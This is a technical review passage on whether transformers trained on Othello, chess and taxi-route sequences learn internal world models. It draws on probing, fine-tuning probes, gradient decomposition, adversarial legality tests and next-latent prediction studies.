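The *next-token partition* groups the states of a game by their set of legal moves. TaxiGPT stores intersections from the same group in similar directions, which raises the question of how far a network trained on next moves represents the state itself rather than only its group.

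### Keeping a difference that doesn't matter yet

A recurrent network has to keep the difference, because it processes a record one token at a time and carries forward only a summary. If the summary after three moves doesn't distinguish D3 from C4, the network can't recover that information later. A transformer can access earlier moves through attention, so it could wait to represent the difference until White has played C3 and then compute it from the moves.

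Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this gap in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They cite a proof that a recurrent network must keep everything that bears on any later token if it is to predict the next token as well as possible, but they only hypothesize that the same information must be present somewhere across a transformer's layers at each position.

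The test used a simple source that produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match, and then repeats. Once an observer knows where each group of three begins, the first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point must also work out where the groups begin. The observer can have 36 possible belief states, each a set of probabilities for where the source is in its cycle and what it will produce.

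Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on these bits and fitted a linear map from its activations to the belief states. To check that the map captured more than next-bit predictions, they measured the distances between the network's representations of pairs of belief states. Distances between the true belief states explained 95% of the variation in these distances, while differences in next-bit probabilities explained 31%. The network therefore represented many beliefs differently even though they lead to the same next prediction.

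The linear map worked only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations from all the layers. No single layer contained all the distinctions. The last layer needs them least, because it only has to produce the next token. A probe on one layer can therefore make two states look merged when the network still distinguishes them in other layers. Combining layers also gives the map more inputs, so its success is somewhat weaker evidence than success on a single layer would be.

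If the players in a game like Othello choose moves randomly, the board determines the probabilities of all future moves, so each board would be a separate belief state. The source of bits has only five hidden states, whereas Othello has far more boards than any residual stream has dimensions. Shai and colleagues conclude that a network must compress the boards in some way, but do not say what it would discard.

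### Fine-tuning on random labels

Keyon Vafa, who led the 2024 taxi study, returned to the question with a different group in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025). Their new method, the *inductive bias probe*, tests how a network generalises from a few examples of a new task. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way rather than another. A network that relies on the board should apply what it learns about one record to any other record that leads to the same board. Unlike the probes in earlier sections, this one doesn't read activations.

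For Othello, it works like this:

1. Flip a coin for each board to label it 0 or 1. All records that lead to the same board get the same label.
2. Take a trained network and fine-tune it, which means training it further, on 100 labelled records.
3. Have the fine-tuned network label other records.
4. Repeat with 100 different sets of labels, starting from the original network each time.

Let φ(*x*) be the board that record *x* leads to, and *m*_D(*x*) the label that the network gives *x* after fine-tuning on dataset *D*. The two scores are

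R-IB = P( *m*_D(*x*) = *m*_D(*x*′) | φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( *m*_D(*x*) = *m*_D(*x*′) | φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′) )

where the probabilities are over datasets and pairs of records. R-IB measures how often the network gives the same label to two records of the same board. D-IB measures how often it gives different labels to records of different boards. They are the fine-tuning counterparts of compression and distinction. A network that labelled everything 0 would do perfectly on R-IB and fail completely on D-IB. The researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

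In ordinary games, two move sequences that lead to the same board almost always contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could score well just by recognising reorderings. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues chose one board that 210 ten-move openings reach, and used only those openings and their shorter beginnings. The Othello scores therefore cover a small set of early positions.

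The researchers tested five architectures, including RNNs and LSTMs, which are recurrent networks, and Mamba and Mamba-2, which are newer designs that also carry forward a summary of earlier input. After each model was trained on 20 million games, its top prediction was a legal move more than 99% of the time. As a baseline, the researchers fine-tuned networks with random weights and no earlier training on Othello.

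| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

None of the trained networks comes close to a perfect score. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks predict legal moves but don't rely on the board when they learn new tasks. They found a similar failure outside games. A transformer predicted planetary orbits accurately, but when they fine-tuned it to predict forces, its predictions implied a different, false law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

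The baselines make the Othello scores harder to interpret. A transformer with random weights, which can't have had a better model of the board than the trained one, matched its R-IB and had a higher D-IB. Training on Othello lowered D-IB in all five architectures, so it made the networks more inclined to treat different boards alike.

### Boards that share their legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks treated different boards alike when the boards had the same legal moves. To test this, they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and for pairs with different legal moves. The transformer scored 0.458 on the first kind of pair and 0.625 on the second. The other four networks also scored lower on the first kind, with the smallest gap for the LSTM (0.519 against 0.610) and the largest for the RNN (0.521 against 0.798). All five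 networks were therefore more likely to confuse two boards if they had the same legal moves.

They also fine-tuned networks on a million games to predict the full board. Even when a predicted board contained errors, its legal moves often matched those of the real board exactly. In their words, the network recovers "enough of" the board to calculate the legal next moves. The strength of this evidence depends on how often a wrong disc changes the legal moves. A useful baseline would be how often the legal moves stay the same after changing the same number of randomly chosen discs.

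A simpler possible explanation for the D-IB gap is that boards with the same legal moves are also more alike in general. The two boards at the start of this section differ in only two squares, and a learner that represents every square accurately might still assume that such similar boards have the same label. That assumption is wrong when the labels are coin flips, but it is reasonable for most tasks.

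The problem is easy to measure in a second world that Vafa and colleagues tested, in which a walker moves along a line of five positions. The walker can go left, go right or stay, but can't step off either end. Positions 2, 3 and 4 therefore allow the same moves, while 1 and 5 each allow a different set. Counting each pair once, positions with the same legal moves are 1.3 steps apart on average, and positions with different legal moves are 2.3 steps apart. A network that represented the walker's exact position, and generalised from each position to its neighbours, would show the same kind of gap that the researchers attribute to legal moves. A fairer comparison would use pairs equally far apart on the line, or pairs that differ in the same number of squares on the board.

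### Where the training signal comes from

A study of how the board representation arises in training provides stronger evidence for a bias towards legal moves. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call a feature useless for the next token if a perfect next-token predictor would not need it at that point. In their Othello experiment, a disc is useful if changing its colour would change the legal moves, and useless otherwise. They ask why a network would learn to represent useless discs.

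Training adjusts the weights using gradients, which give the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the prediction error, or loss. Rofin and colleagues split the gradient according to how it relates to one vector in the residual stream, the one at layer *k* and position *i*. Let *L*ⱼ be the loss for the prediction made at position *j*. Let *L*ⱼ* be the same loss, calculated while treating the chosen vector as a constant, so that no gradient passes through it. The three parts are

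direct = ∇*L*ᵢ − ∇*L*ᵢ*

pre-cached = Σ (∇*L*ⱼ − ∇*L*ⱼ*), summed over all *j* ≠ *i*

shared = Σ ∇*L*ⱼ*, summed over all *j*

The starred terms cancel when one adds the parts, which leaves the whole gradient, Σ ∇*L*ⱼ.

For the vector after "F5 F6 D3", the direct part comes from predicting White's next move, and it does nothing to separate this board from the one with a disc on C4. The pre-cached part comes from later predictions that use this vector through attention. For example, predicting Black's reply to C3 is easier if an earlier position has already recorded what is on D3. The shared part comes from gradients that don't pass through the vector. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so weights that learn to represent D3 where it affects the next move will tend to represent it everywhere else too.

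Rofin and colleagues can block two of these signals. *Myopic* training removes the pre-cached part by blocking the gradient from each prediction to the activations at other positions. Later positions can still read earlier ones, but training no longer adjusts the earlier activations to help later predictions. *Untied* training uses one set of weights up to a chosen position and another set after it, so what one set learns doesn't carry over to the other.

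A small artificial task shows the effect of each. The network receives ten random letters from an alphabet of three, and must then continue with whichever letter most often followed "A". A two-layer network can solve this if its first layer marks every letter that comes after an "A" and its second layer counts the marked letters. The marks don't help predict the random letters. With ordinary or untied training, the networks were right at least 99% of the time on the first letter they had to work out. With myopic training, they were right only 76% of the time, whether or not the weights were tied. When a feature is useful only to later layers at later positions, the network can learn to build it for that purpose only through the pre-cached signal.

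The Othello experiment used a six-layer transformer trained on about five million random games. Linear probes read useful discs better than useless ones at every layer, and the gap grew with depth. To find the cause, Rofin and colleagues trained the network a second time from the same random weights, with the same games in the same order. At each step they compared the probe's current reading of a disc with its reading in the finished network:

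*R* = ½ (*w* · *r* − *w* · *r*_final)²

Here *w* is the probe's direction, *r* is the vector in the partly trained network, and *r*_final is the vector in the finished one. The influence of each part of the gradient is the total amount by which it reduces *R* over training. The table gives 95% confidence intervals.

| Part of the gradient | Useful discs | Useless discs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
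| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless discs, the interval for the direct part includes zero, as expected if these discs don't affect the next move. The network learns to represent them anyway, mostly because it shares weights across positions. The combined influence is larger for useful discs, which explains why probes read them better. This comparison is also less open to the objection about similar boards, because it compares how well the network represents a single disc when it matters and when it doesn't.

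The pre-cached influence looks small, but myopic training made the network much worse. Training was unstable, the network never predicted moves as well as the ordinary one, and the board was much harder to read from it. A likely reason is that many of the network's calculations build on results from earlier positions. Maar's account of Othello-GPT, in which each layer copies colours from earlier drafts of the board, would depend on such results. If training doesn't reward accuracy in those drafts, later positions have little to copy.

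These measurements are rough. Rofin and colleagues trained one Othello network of each kind and measured influence on only the 16 central squares, at every fourth move. They describe the results for individual squares as quite noisy. The intervals don't reflect how much the result would vary between training runs.

### Lost, unfinished or less distinct

Networks that kept only the legal-move group would have no model of the state, but complete merging is hard to reconcile with how well the networks predict moves. In the opening example, a network has to separate B3 from C2 as soon as White plays C3, and the transformer of Vafa and colleagues predicted a legal move 99.9% of the time. It might do this by recomputing the board from the record, so accuracy alone doesn't rule out merging. The near-perfect readings of the board that Nanda and colleagues got from Othello-GPT are stronger evidence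 against it, since they suggest that the network ignores very few discs, if any.

Grouping may also be a stage of learning. Beckmann and colleagues tracked a small taxi model as it trained on random walks. The average activations for an intersection specified its legal moves before they reliably distinguished it from other intersections, which suggests that the network first sorted intersections into groups and then separated those within each group. The grouping strengthened early in training and weakened later, but it did not disappear, so it can't be only a stage. Too little training may also partly explain the gap that Rofin and colleagues found in Othello, because they trained their network with a single pass through about a quarter as many games as Vafa and colleagues used.

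The taxi results best fit a third description, in which the network represents the full state but places states with the same legal moves close together. TaxiGPT's intersections fall into 104 groups by legal moves. In 91% of cases, an intersection's direction is more similar to its own group's average than to any other group's. Yet the activations identify the exact intersection almost every time. Beckmann and colleagues present this as a reply to the 2025 criticism, since a bias towards legal moves can exist alongside an accurate map.

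The three parts of the gradient give a reason to expect this arrangement. All three can train a network to represent differences that affect the next move, but only the pre-cached and shared parts train it to represent other differences. Differences between states that allow the same moves would then be present but less distinct, and so easier to lose when activations are noisy or further training changes the weights. Beckmann and colleagues measured how closely the taxi model's representations of states follow their legal moves, but nobody has done the same for an Othello network's representations of whole boards.

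### What fine-tuning reveals

The argument that merging is evidence against a world model rests mainly on networks that the researchers had fine-tuned. Vafa and colleagues have a good reason for testing networks this way. If a network represents the board but doesn't use that representation for new tasks, the representation is of limited use to people who adapt the network to those tasks.

Still, fine-tuning changes the network, so the outcome depends on the new data and the training procedure as well as on the original network. With 10 labelled records, the transformer scored 0.862 on R-IB and 0.363 on D-IB. With 500, it scored 0.578 and 0.853. Although the original network was the same, it seems to merge boards after fine-tuning on 10 records and to split them after 500. A possible explanation is that coin-flip labels force the network to magnify small differences between similar boards,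 which also magnifies differences between records of the same board.

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, shows that the choice of fine-tuning task can affect how widely a network can use new information. Park trained a transformer on seven kinds of geometry question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The network received only code numbers for the cities, but its activations came to contain a recognisable world map. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on one kind of question that included them. After fine-tuning on angles, the network could use the new cities to a considerable extent in the other kinds of question, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances.

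Both versions started from the same network with the same map, so the failure after training on distances doesn't show that the map was missing. Park suggests that the representation may be fractured in a way the map doesn't reveal, or that fine-tuning may fail to make the right changes to a good representation. Park's test adds new places to a world, while the Othello test gives new labels to existing boards, so the comparison is only indirect.

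The 2025 study also includes more natural tasks, and the results look quite different. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the Othello networks to answer three questions about the board, and did the same with untrained networks. The transformer's accuracy was:

| Question | Untrained | Trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Are there more black or white discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does Black have more discs in the top or bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
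| Does Black have more discs along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Counting black and white discs requires the colour of every disc, including those that don't affect the next move. The gain of 20 percentage points suggests that the trained network had much of this information in a form that fine-tuning could use. Training on Othello also improved the other four architectures' accuracy on all three questions.

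Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better inductive bias scores did better on these questions, which would support using the scores to predict performance on new tasks. They combine the scores into the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and report its correlations with accuracy as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks gives nearly the same magnitudes, but all three are negative, so networks with a higher ratio did worse. Much of the negative correlation comes from the untrained RNN, whose D-IB of 0.990 gives it a ratio several times higher than any other network's. If both RNNs are excluded, too few trained networks remain to establish a relationship in either direction.

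Applying the coin-flip test to a network trained to print the full board after every move would help show what the test measures. Such a network must distinguish all boards, even those with the same legal moves. If it also scored poorly, low scores would be better evidence about fine-tuning on random labels than about whether a network represents the board.

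## How training data and objective change the result

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues also tested Li and colleagues' two Othello-GPTs, one trained on championship games and the other on random legal games. They tested for compression, which means treating different sequences of moves that lead to the same board alike, and distinction, which means telling different boards apart.

| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
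|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random games nearly passes the compression test, scoring far above any taxi model. The network trained on championship games fails it almost every time.

Vafa and colleagues then ran the random and adversarial detour tests from the taxi experiment on both networks. The table gives the share of games without an illegal move.

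| Chance of a detour at each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship games, random | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Championship games, adversarial | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random games, random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random games, adversarial | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Li and colleagues had already reported very different error rates for the two networks on unseen games, 5.17% and 0.01%. Vafa and colleagues nevertheless say that older measures show the networks performing similarly.

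The championship network's higher error rate explains part of the collapse. Suppose the network made no mistakes before its first detour, and 5.17% of its own moves were illegal after that. With detours at 1%, 10% and 50% of moves, it would complete about 67%, 10% and 21% of 60-move games, respectively. With random detours, it actually completed 66%, 5% and 1%. Rare detours therefore seem to do little more than return the network to its usual error rate, while frequent ones lead it into positions where it does much worse.

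The perfect score without detours is the surprising result, because a network that made mistakes at its usual rate would complete only about 4% of games. Because the network always plays its most probable move, it probably stays in very familiar positions. If every game began from the starting position, it would play the same game each time.

### Amount, coverage and preference

The two training sets differ in at least three ways that could matter:

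- **Amount.** Li and colleagues trained on about 112,000 championship games but had 20 million random ones.
- **Coverage.** Expert games visit a narrow range of positions, and Vafa and colleagues took their test boards from random games.
- **Preference.** Experts avoid bad moves, so a good predictor of their games gives many legal moves a very low probability.

A network's preference among valid moves could lower its compression and distinction scores, because both tests treat a probability below 1% as a rejection. Preference can't explain the detour results by itself, since those depend only on the network's top move. The Othello experiments can't separate the effects of the amount of training data and its coverage. Training a network on 112,000 random games would be a simple way to separate them.

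The noisy shortest-paths taxi model was much larger than the shortest-paths model and trained on about ten times as many routes, but it did no better on compression. Its training routes also carry information about traffic, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of training data.

### Soundness and completeness

Balogh and Jelasity separate these causes better, using chess. They call a network *sound* if its chosen move is legal after every legal record:

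*m*(*s*) ∈ *W*(*s*)

Here *s* is any legal record of an unfinished game, *W*(*s*) is the set of legal next moves, and *m*(*s*) is the move the network chooses, usually its most probable one. A *complete* network can also produce every legal game. Vafa and colleagues' definition of recovery requires both soundness and completeness. Soundness needs no probability threshold, and a network can be sound even if it never plays a bad move.

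There is a theoretical reason to require only soundness, meaning that every sequence a model produces is valid. The training data contain only legal games, so no training game will contradict a learner whose rules are too permissive. But a learner that accepts only the games it has seen will miss other legal ones. Balogh and Jelasity cite a 1967 proof by E. Mark Gold that no method can find the exact rules from such examples in general, even when the rules are simple enough for a finite automaton. They also cite a 2024 result by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan that a learner can learn to produce only valid sequences under reasonable assumptions. It can do this by keeping to a safe part of the language, without knowing exactly which sequences are valid.

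These results concern learners that might face any of a large class of rule sets, so they don't prove that a network can't learn all the rules of chess. Random games also provide indirect evidence about illegal moves. If players choose among all legal moves with equal probability, a move that never appears in a certain kind of position is probably illegal, whereas in expert games it may be missing only because it's a bad move.

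### Steering a network into an illegal move

A single illegal move shows that a network isn't sound. To find one, Balogh and Jelasity have an adversary play White against the network. The adversary makes only legal moves, and it wins if the network's top prediction is an illegal move or wrongly indicates that the game is over. Each test begins with one of 1,000 ten-move openings from the network's training data.

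Their strongest adversary looks one move ahead. For each legal move *a*, it checks how much probability the network would then give to its most likely illegal reply, and it plays the move with the highest value:

max over illegal *b* of *M*(*b* | *s*, *a*)

A variant sums the probabilities of the illegal replies instead of taking the largest. Other opponents choose moves at random, choose the network's least probable legal move (the adversarial detour from the taxi tests), or try to make a probe decode the board incorrectly.

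The researchers trained 12-layer transformers on six sets of games. The next table covers the networks trained on next-token prediction, with the variant as the adversary.

| Training games | Illegal moves in ordinary unseen games | Random opponent succeeds | Adversary succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 3.66% | 95.4% | 100.0% |
| 2 million random | 0.86% | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 0.14% | 67.3% | 99.4% |
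| 500,000 high-quality (Millionbase) | 3.60% | 82.3% | 100.0% |
| 8 million by chess engines | 0.23% | 14.9% | 64.4% |
| 16 million human (Lichess) | 0.15% | 10.7% | 48.1% |

None of the networks is sound. The network trained on 10 million random games makes an illegal move about once in 700 ordinary moves, yet the adversary almost always causes one. In the main experiments, choosing the network's least probable legal move usually worked about as well as moving at random. The adversarial detours in the Othello test used this weak strategy, so the high scores there are little evidence of how the random-game Othello-GPT would do against a stronger adversary. That model isn't sound by the strict definition anyway, because its top move is occasionally illegal.

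The first three rows show that the number of games matters when their source stays the same. Networks trained on 500,000 games from either source have similar ordinary accuracy, and the adversary defeats both every time. A shortage of games alone could therefore explain the championship Othello network's mistakes. This supports Karvonen's suspicion that the human Othello dataset was too small, although the chess results may not carry over exactly to Othello.

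The low success rates for the large human and engine datasets are partly misleading. Games between the Lichess network and the random opponent lasted an average of 50 moves after the opening, compared with 107 for the network trained on 10 million random games. The Lichess network probably checkmates a random player quickly, so it has fewer moves in which to make mistakes.

The Lichess network also benefits from familiar openings. When Balogh and Jelasity started games with 60 random legal moves, the random opponent's success rate against the network rose from 10.7% to 49.5%, and that of the original version of the adversary rose from about 39% to 86.4%. The network and the amount of training were the same with and without the random openings, and a preference for good moves can't by itself make an illegal move the top prediction. This is good evidence that the coverage of the training data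 matters separately from its amount.

### Training on all legal moves, or on the board

Balogh and Jelasity also changed the objective. In one recipe, the target at each point is a uniform distribution over the legal choices, first for the starting square and then for the destination. The games then determine which positions the network trains on, but not how much probability it should give each legal move. Another recipe adds a linear probe that predicts the board state from the last layer, and trains the network and probe together.

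| Objective | 10 million random: random opponent | 10 million random: adversary | Lichess: random opponent | Lichess: adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 67.3% | 99.4% | 10.7% | 48.1% |
| All legal moves | 87.4% | 96.7% | 91.4% | 95.1% |
| Next token and board | 69.9% | 99.5% | 7.5% | 41.7% |
| All legal moves and board | 83.9% | 91.1% | 85.2% | 94.7% |

For the Lichess games, training on all legal moves lowered the rate of illegal moves in ordinary games from 0.15% to 0.02%. It appears to do a lot of harm in games against the random opponent, probably because a network that doesn't favor good moves takes longer to win. Those games lasted 132 moves on average after the opening, close to the 150-move limit on training games, and many of the networks break down once a game passes that limit.

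Balogh and Jelasity take this breakdown to mean that the networks lack a representation of the board that is independent of game length, but a simpler explanation may be enough. The GPT-2 architecture learns a separate vector for each position in a record, and training never adjusts the vectors for positions beyond the longest game. When the researchers repeated the experiments with the LLaMA architecture, which encodes position differently, some networks could predict legal moves past that length.

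The ordinary error rates are therefore a better guide to the effect of preference. Training on all legal moves lowered them for all three sets of human or engine games but for none of the random sets. If the only benefit were more information about each position, the random sets should have improved too. This suggests that expert preferences make the rules harder to learn, apart from any effect of the amount or coverage of the data.

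Training on the board made little difference to how often the adversary succeeded. For the network trained on 10 million random games, it raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5% to almost 100%, but the adversary still succeeded nearly every time. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks, the board that the probe reads has no causal role in predicting moves.

That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they read the board only from the last layer. In Othello-GPT, edits to the board have an effect in the middle layers but not in the last ones. Balogh and Jelasity also found that the changes in activations that would help the probe were nearly at right angles to those that would help the move predictions, but unrelated directions in a space of 768 dimensions usually are. Their experiment does show that training a network to make its board readable doesn't necessarily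 make its moves legal.

### Predicting the next internal state

Teoh and colleagues add an objective that rewards a network for having something like an update rule. In *next-latent prediction*, a small extra network *p* takes the transformer's last-layer vector *h* after one token, together with the next token *x*, and predicts the transformer's next vector:

*ĥ*ₜ₊₁ = *p*(*h*ₜ, *x*ₜ₊₁)

The total loss is

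*L* = *L*(next token) + λ₁ *L*(vector) + λ₂ *L*(prediction)

The vector term measures how far *ĥ*ₜ₊₁ is from the real *h*ₜ₊₁. The prediction term measures the difference between the next-token probabilities computed from the two vectors. Teoh and colleagues treat the real *h*ₜ₊₁ as a fixed target, because the transformer could otherwise reduce the loss by making all its vectors alike. They can also apply *p* several times, feeding each predicted vector back in with the next real token. After training they discard *p*, and the transformer runs as usual.

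The records "F5 F6 D3" and "F5 F6 C4" from the previous section show why this should help. A transformer that only predicts the next move could produce the same last-layer vector for both, then use the earlier moves to distinguish them once White plays C3. The extra network receives only the previous vector and "C3", so it can predict different results for the two records only if their vectors already differ.

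Teoh and colleagues prove that if the next-token and next-vector predictions are both perfect, *h* must be a *belief state*, which means it contains everything in the record that helps predict the future. The next-token probabilities can be read from *h*, and once a token is chosen, *p* gives the next vector. Repeating these steps to the end can generate every possible future with the right probability from *h* alone.

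This guarantees that *h* contains all the relevant information, but *h* may also contain irrelevant information. A vector that stored the whole record would also be a belief state. Only the limited size of the vector and the difficulty of predicting unnecessary details can push training towards a compact state, so whether training produces one is an empirical question.

For the taxi task, Teoh and colleagues trained models on random walks with four objectives. Multi-token prediction uses the same vector to predict several later tokens as well as the next one. Joint multi-token prediction also gives the model the earlier of those tokens when it predicts the later ones. The last column estimates how many dimensions the last-layer vectors effectively use.

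| Objective | Compression | Valid routes | Valid routes, random detours at 75% of steps | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.65 | 97.0% | 85% | 160.1 |
| Multi-token | 0.64 | 98.1% | 95% | 57.7 |
| Joint multi-token | 0.32 | 97.1% | 87% | 215.8 |
| Next-latent | 0.71 | 98.7% | 95% | 52.7 |

Next-latent prediction has the best result in every column, tying with multi-token prediction on detours. A map drawn from its routes has few false streets, and most of the errors are local. But its compression score is only modestly higher than that of ordinary training, by 0.06. The ordinary network here already scores 0.15 higher than TaxiGPT, which is larger but was trained for fewer passes through the data.

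The measures don't always agree. A network trained with multi-token prediction handles detours much better than one trained the ordinary way and uses about a third as many dimensions, but its compression score is no higher. Joint prediction halves the compression score without making the network worse at detours. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* argues that multi-token prediction pushes a network towards belief states. The smaller number of dimensions fits that argument, but the compression score does not. That score may be a poor test of this, since most compression failures in TaxiGPT came from errors later in the route.

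Next-latent prediction also helped on other tasks. In Countdown, a network must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Networks solved 33.1% of problems with ordinary training and 54.2% with next-latent prediction one step ahead. At eight steps ahead, the advantage of next-latent prediction over multi-token prediction shrank to 0.5 percentage points (57.8% against 57.3%). In another task, several paths lead out from a central point, and the network must find the one that leads to a named end point. Networks trained with next-latent prediction solved nearly every case at all three sizes tested, while those trained with each of the other objectives failed on at least one size.

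Teoh and colleagues' results show that the objective changes what a network can do and reduces the number of dimensions its vectors use. They did not study what those vectors represent, so their results do not show that the network has learned a more accurate map.

### A question about transformers or about one network

Whether a transformer learns a world model depends on the training games, the objective and the amount of training. The two Othello-GPTs share an architecture, but one scores 0.98 on compression and the other scores 0.00. One successful network is enough to show that a transformer can learn to track a state and use it, but one failure doesn't show that transformers can't, because the same architecture may succeed with other data.

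Architecture still makes some difference, but in these results its effect depends on the training data. With next-token training on the Lichess games, the original version of the adversary succeeded against the LLaMA network 65.9% of the time, compared with about 39% for GPT-2. With 10 million random games, the rates were 97.9% and 97.2%. A comparison between architectures on one training set is therefore hard to generalise.

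Some limits come from the architecture. Teoh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to track the result of a series of shuffles of five objects. Neither ordinary nor next-latent training on series of 12 shuffles produced a transformer that could handle 36. A transformer given ordinary training on series of 36 also failed. This fits a theoretical result that, under a widely held conjecture, the number of layers a transformer needs for this task grows with the length of the series.

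The small extra network from next-latent training was more than 95% accurate on series of 36 shuffles, although it had also trained only on series of 12. It applies one shuffle at a time, so it can take as many steps as the series requires. Training did produce an update rule that works on longer sequences, but the rule was in this extra network, which researchers normally discard.

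## What a network would need in order to search

A network that updates its state one move at a time can follow a game if it is given the moves, but thinking ahead requires generating them. *Runtime search* means generating and comparing possible future moves while computing an answer, rather than recalling or approximating a choice learned in training.

A simple search to depth *d* works like this:

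*V*₀(*s*) = *v*(*s*)

*V*_d(*s*) = max over legal moves *a* of *V*_{d−1}(*T*(*s*, *a*))

A search program uses an update rule *T*, which gives the state that follows a state *s* after a move, and a function *v*, which estimates how good a state is. The program plays the move that leads to the state with the highest value. In a two-player game, it takes the minimum instead of the maximum on the opponent's turns. With ten legal moves at every step, looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 final positions.

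The argument that search requires a world model has five premises:

1. Search compares the outcomes of moves that nobody has made yet.
2. Those outcomes depend on where the moves start from, so search needs the current state.
3. The record doesn't contain the states that would follow, so search must compute them.
4. Preferring one outcome to another requires a way to value them.
5. Looking more than one move ahead requires a process that applies the third and fourth steps to its own results, and keeps track of which first move led to each.

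The second and third premises together describe a world model in the fuller sense. If they are right, search requires a usable world model. The last two premises explain why such a model isn't sufficient, much as a road atlas shows the streets but doesn't plan a route.

### Searching without a board, or with the wrong one

A program could search over records of moves without storing a board, so the argument is too strong if it means that a searching program must store one. The program would add each possible move to the record, then each possible reply, and pass every extended record to an evaluator. The record serves as the state, and the program updates it by adding a move, so no part of the program computes one board from another.

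The evaluator's answers still have to depend on the board. It must give different answers for "F5 F6 D3 C3" and "F5 F6 C4 C3", because B3 is legal only after the first. Unless it has stored an answer for every move sequence, it has to work out the relevant facts about the board from the moves. Search therefore needs a way to work out the consequences of imagined moves, and updating a board is only one way to do that.

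An outside program could use Othello-GPT to search by feeding it imagined moves as tokens, which the network would treat like any others. Within a single run there are no tokens for imagined moves, so the network would have to represent them in some other form.

Search doesn't need a correct model either. A route planner with last year's map still searches, and it gives the right answer if none of the changed streets affect the best route. Errors matter only if they change which first move the search ranks best. They are more likely to do so in a deep search, because each step starts from the result of the one before. If a network computed the right successor 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get a line of 20 moves entirely right about 82% of the time. A network that makes bad moves and has low coherence scores may therefore still be searching, but with a faulty model.

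A network that learned its choices in advance might give the same answer as a search without computing any successor states. A good move is therefore weak evidence of search. This possibility doesn't contradict the argument, which is only about what search requires.

### One junction

A version of the small street grid with two streets missing shows the difference:

```
1 — 2 — 3 — 4
|   |       |
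5 — 6 — 7   8
```

A taxi at intersection 6 is going to intersection 8, which is due east. Intersection 7 is a dead end. Suppose one model searches and another takes the legal move that points most nearly toward the destination.

| What the model computes | Searching model | Direction-following model |
|---|---|---|
| Current intersection | 6 | 6 |
| Destination | 8 | East |
| Legal moves | N, E, W | N, E, W |
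| Where those moves lead | 2, 7, 5 | Not needed |
| New intersections after that | 1 and 3, then 4, then 8 | Not needed |
| Comparison | Routes of 4, 6 and 6 moves | Angle between each move and east |
| Choice | N | E |

The direction-following model has to turn back at 7. If it uses only its position and the direction, it will then go east again.

A model could also have learned in training that a taxi at 6 bound for 8 should go north. It would make the same choice as the searching model at this junction, but changing the map could distinguish them. If a new street connected 7 to 8, a searching model that represented the street would immediately go east from 6, while a model relying on the learned choice would still go north. Researchers could try the same test inside a network by editing what it represents as lying east of 7 and checking whether its choice at 6 changes.

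### Othello and taxis again

Search would not help the Othello-GPT trained on random games to predict moves, because each move in its training data was drawn at random from the legal ones. Looking ahead might help the version trained on championship games, since experts choose moves for their consequences. The extra squares that affected this version's predictions when Li and colleagues made their edits are consistent with both look-ahead and learned rules about good play.

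TaxiGPT does have a destination, and its training gives it a reason to compare successors. Before one takes the destination into account, a random walk is equally likely to use each exit. For a taxi at intersection *v* with destination *D*, the probability of move *a* is therefore proportional to

*P*(the walk ends at *D* | the next intersection is *T*(*v*, *a*))

A perfect predictor needs this value for every legal move. Computing it exactly means adding up the probabilities of all the routes that could follow.

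The network seems to use the goal compass as a substitute for search that takes less computation. Beckmann and colleagues compared how strongly the compass and the intersection's own feature favour legal moves towards the destination over legal moves away from it. Turning the compass from away to towards changed the difference in the network's scores by 1.94, whereas the intersection's own feature accounted for a difference of only 0.11. Removing the compass changed the preferred legal move in a third of 2,500 prompts.

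TaxiGPT represents several of the things search would need: the taxi's position, the intersections that each legal turn leads to, and whether the taxi has arrived. At layer 20, a single direction separated every test case in which the taxi was at its destination from those in which it was at least 15 moves away. Adding this direction when the taxi was far from its destination made "end" the top prediction at least 98% of the time.

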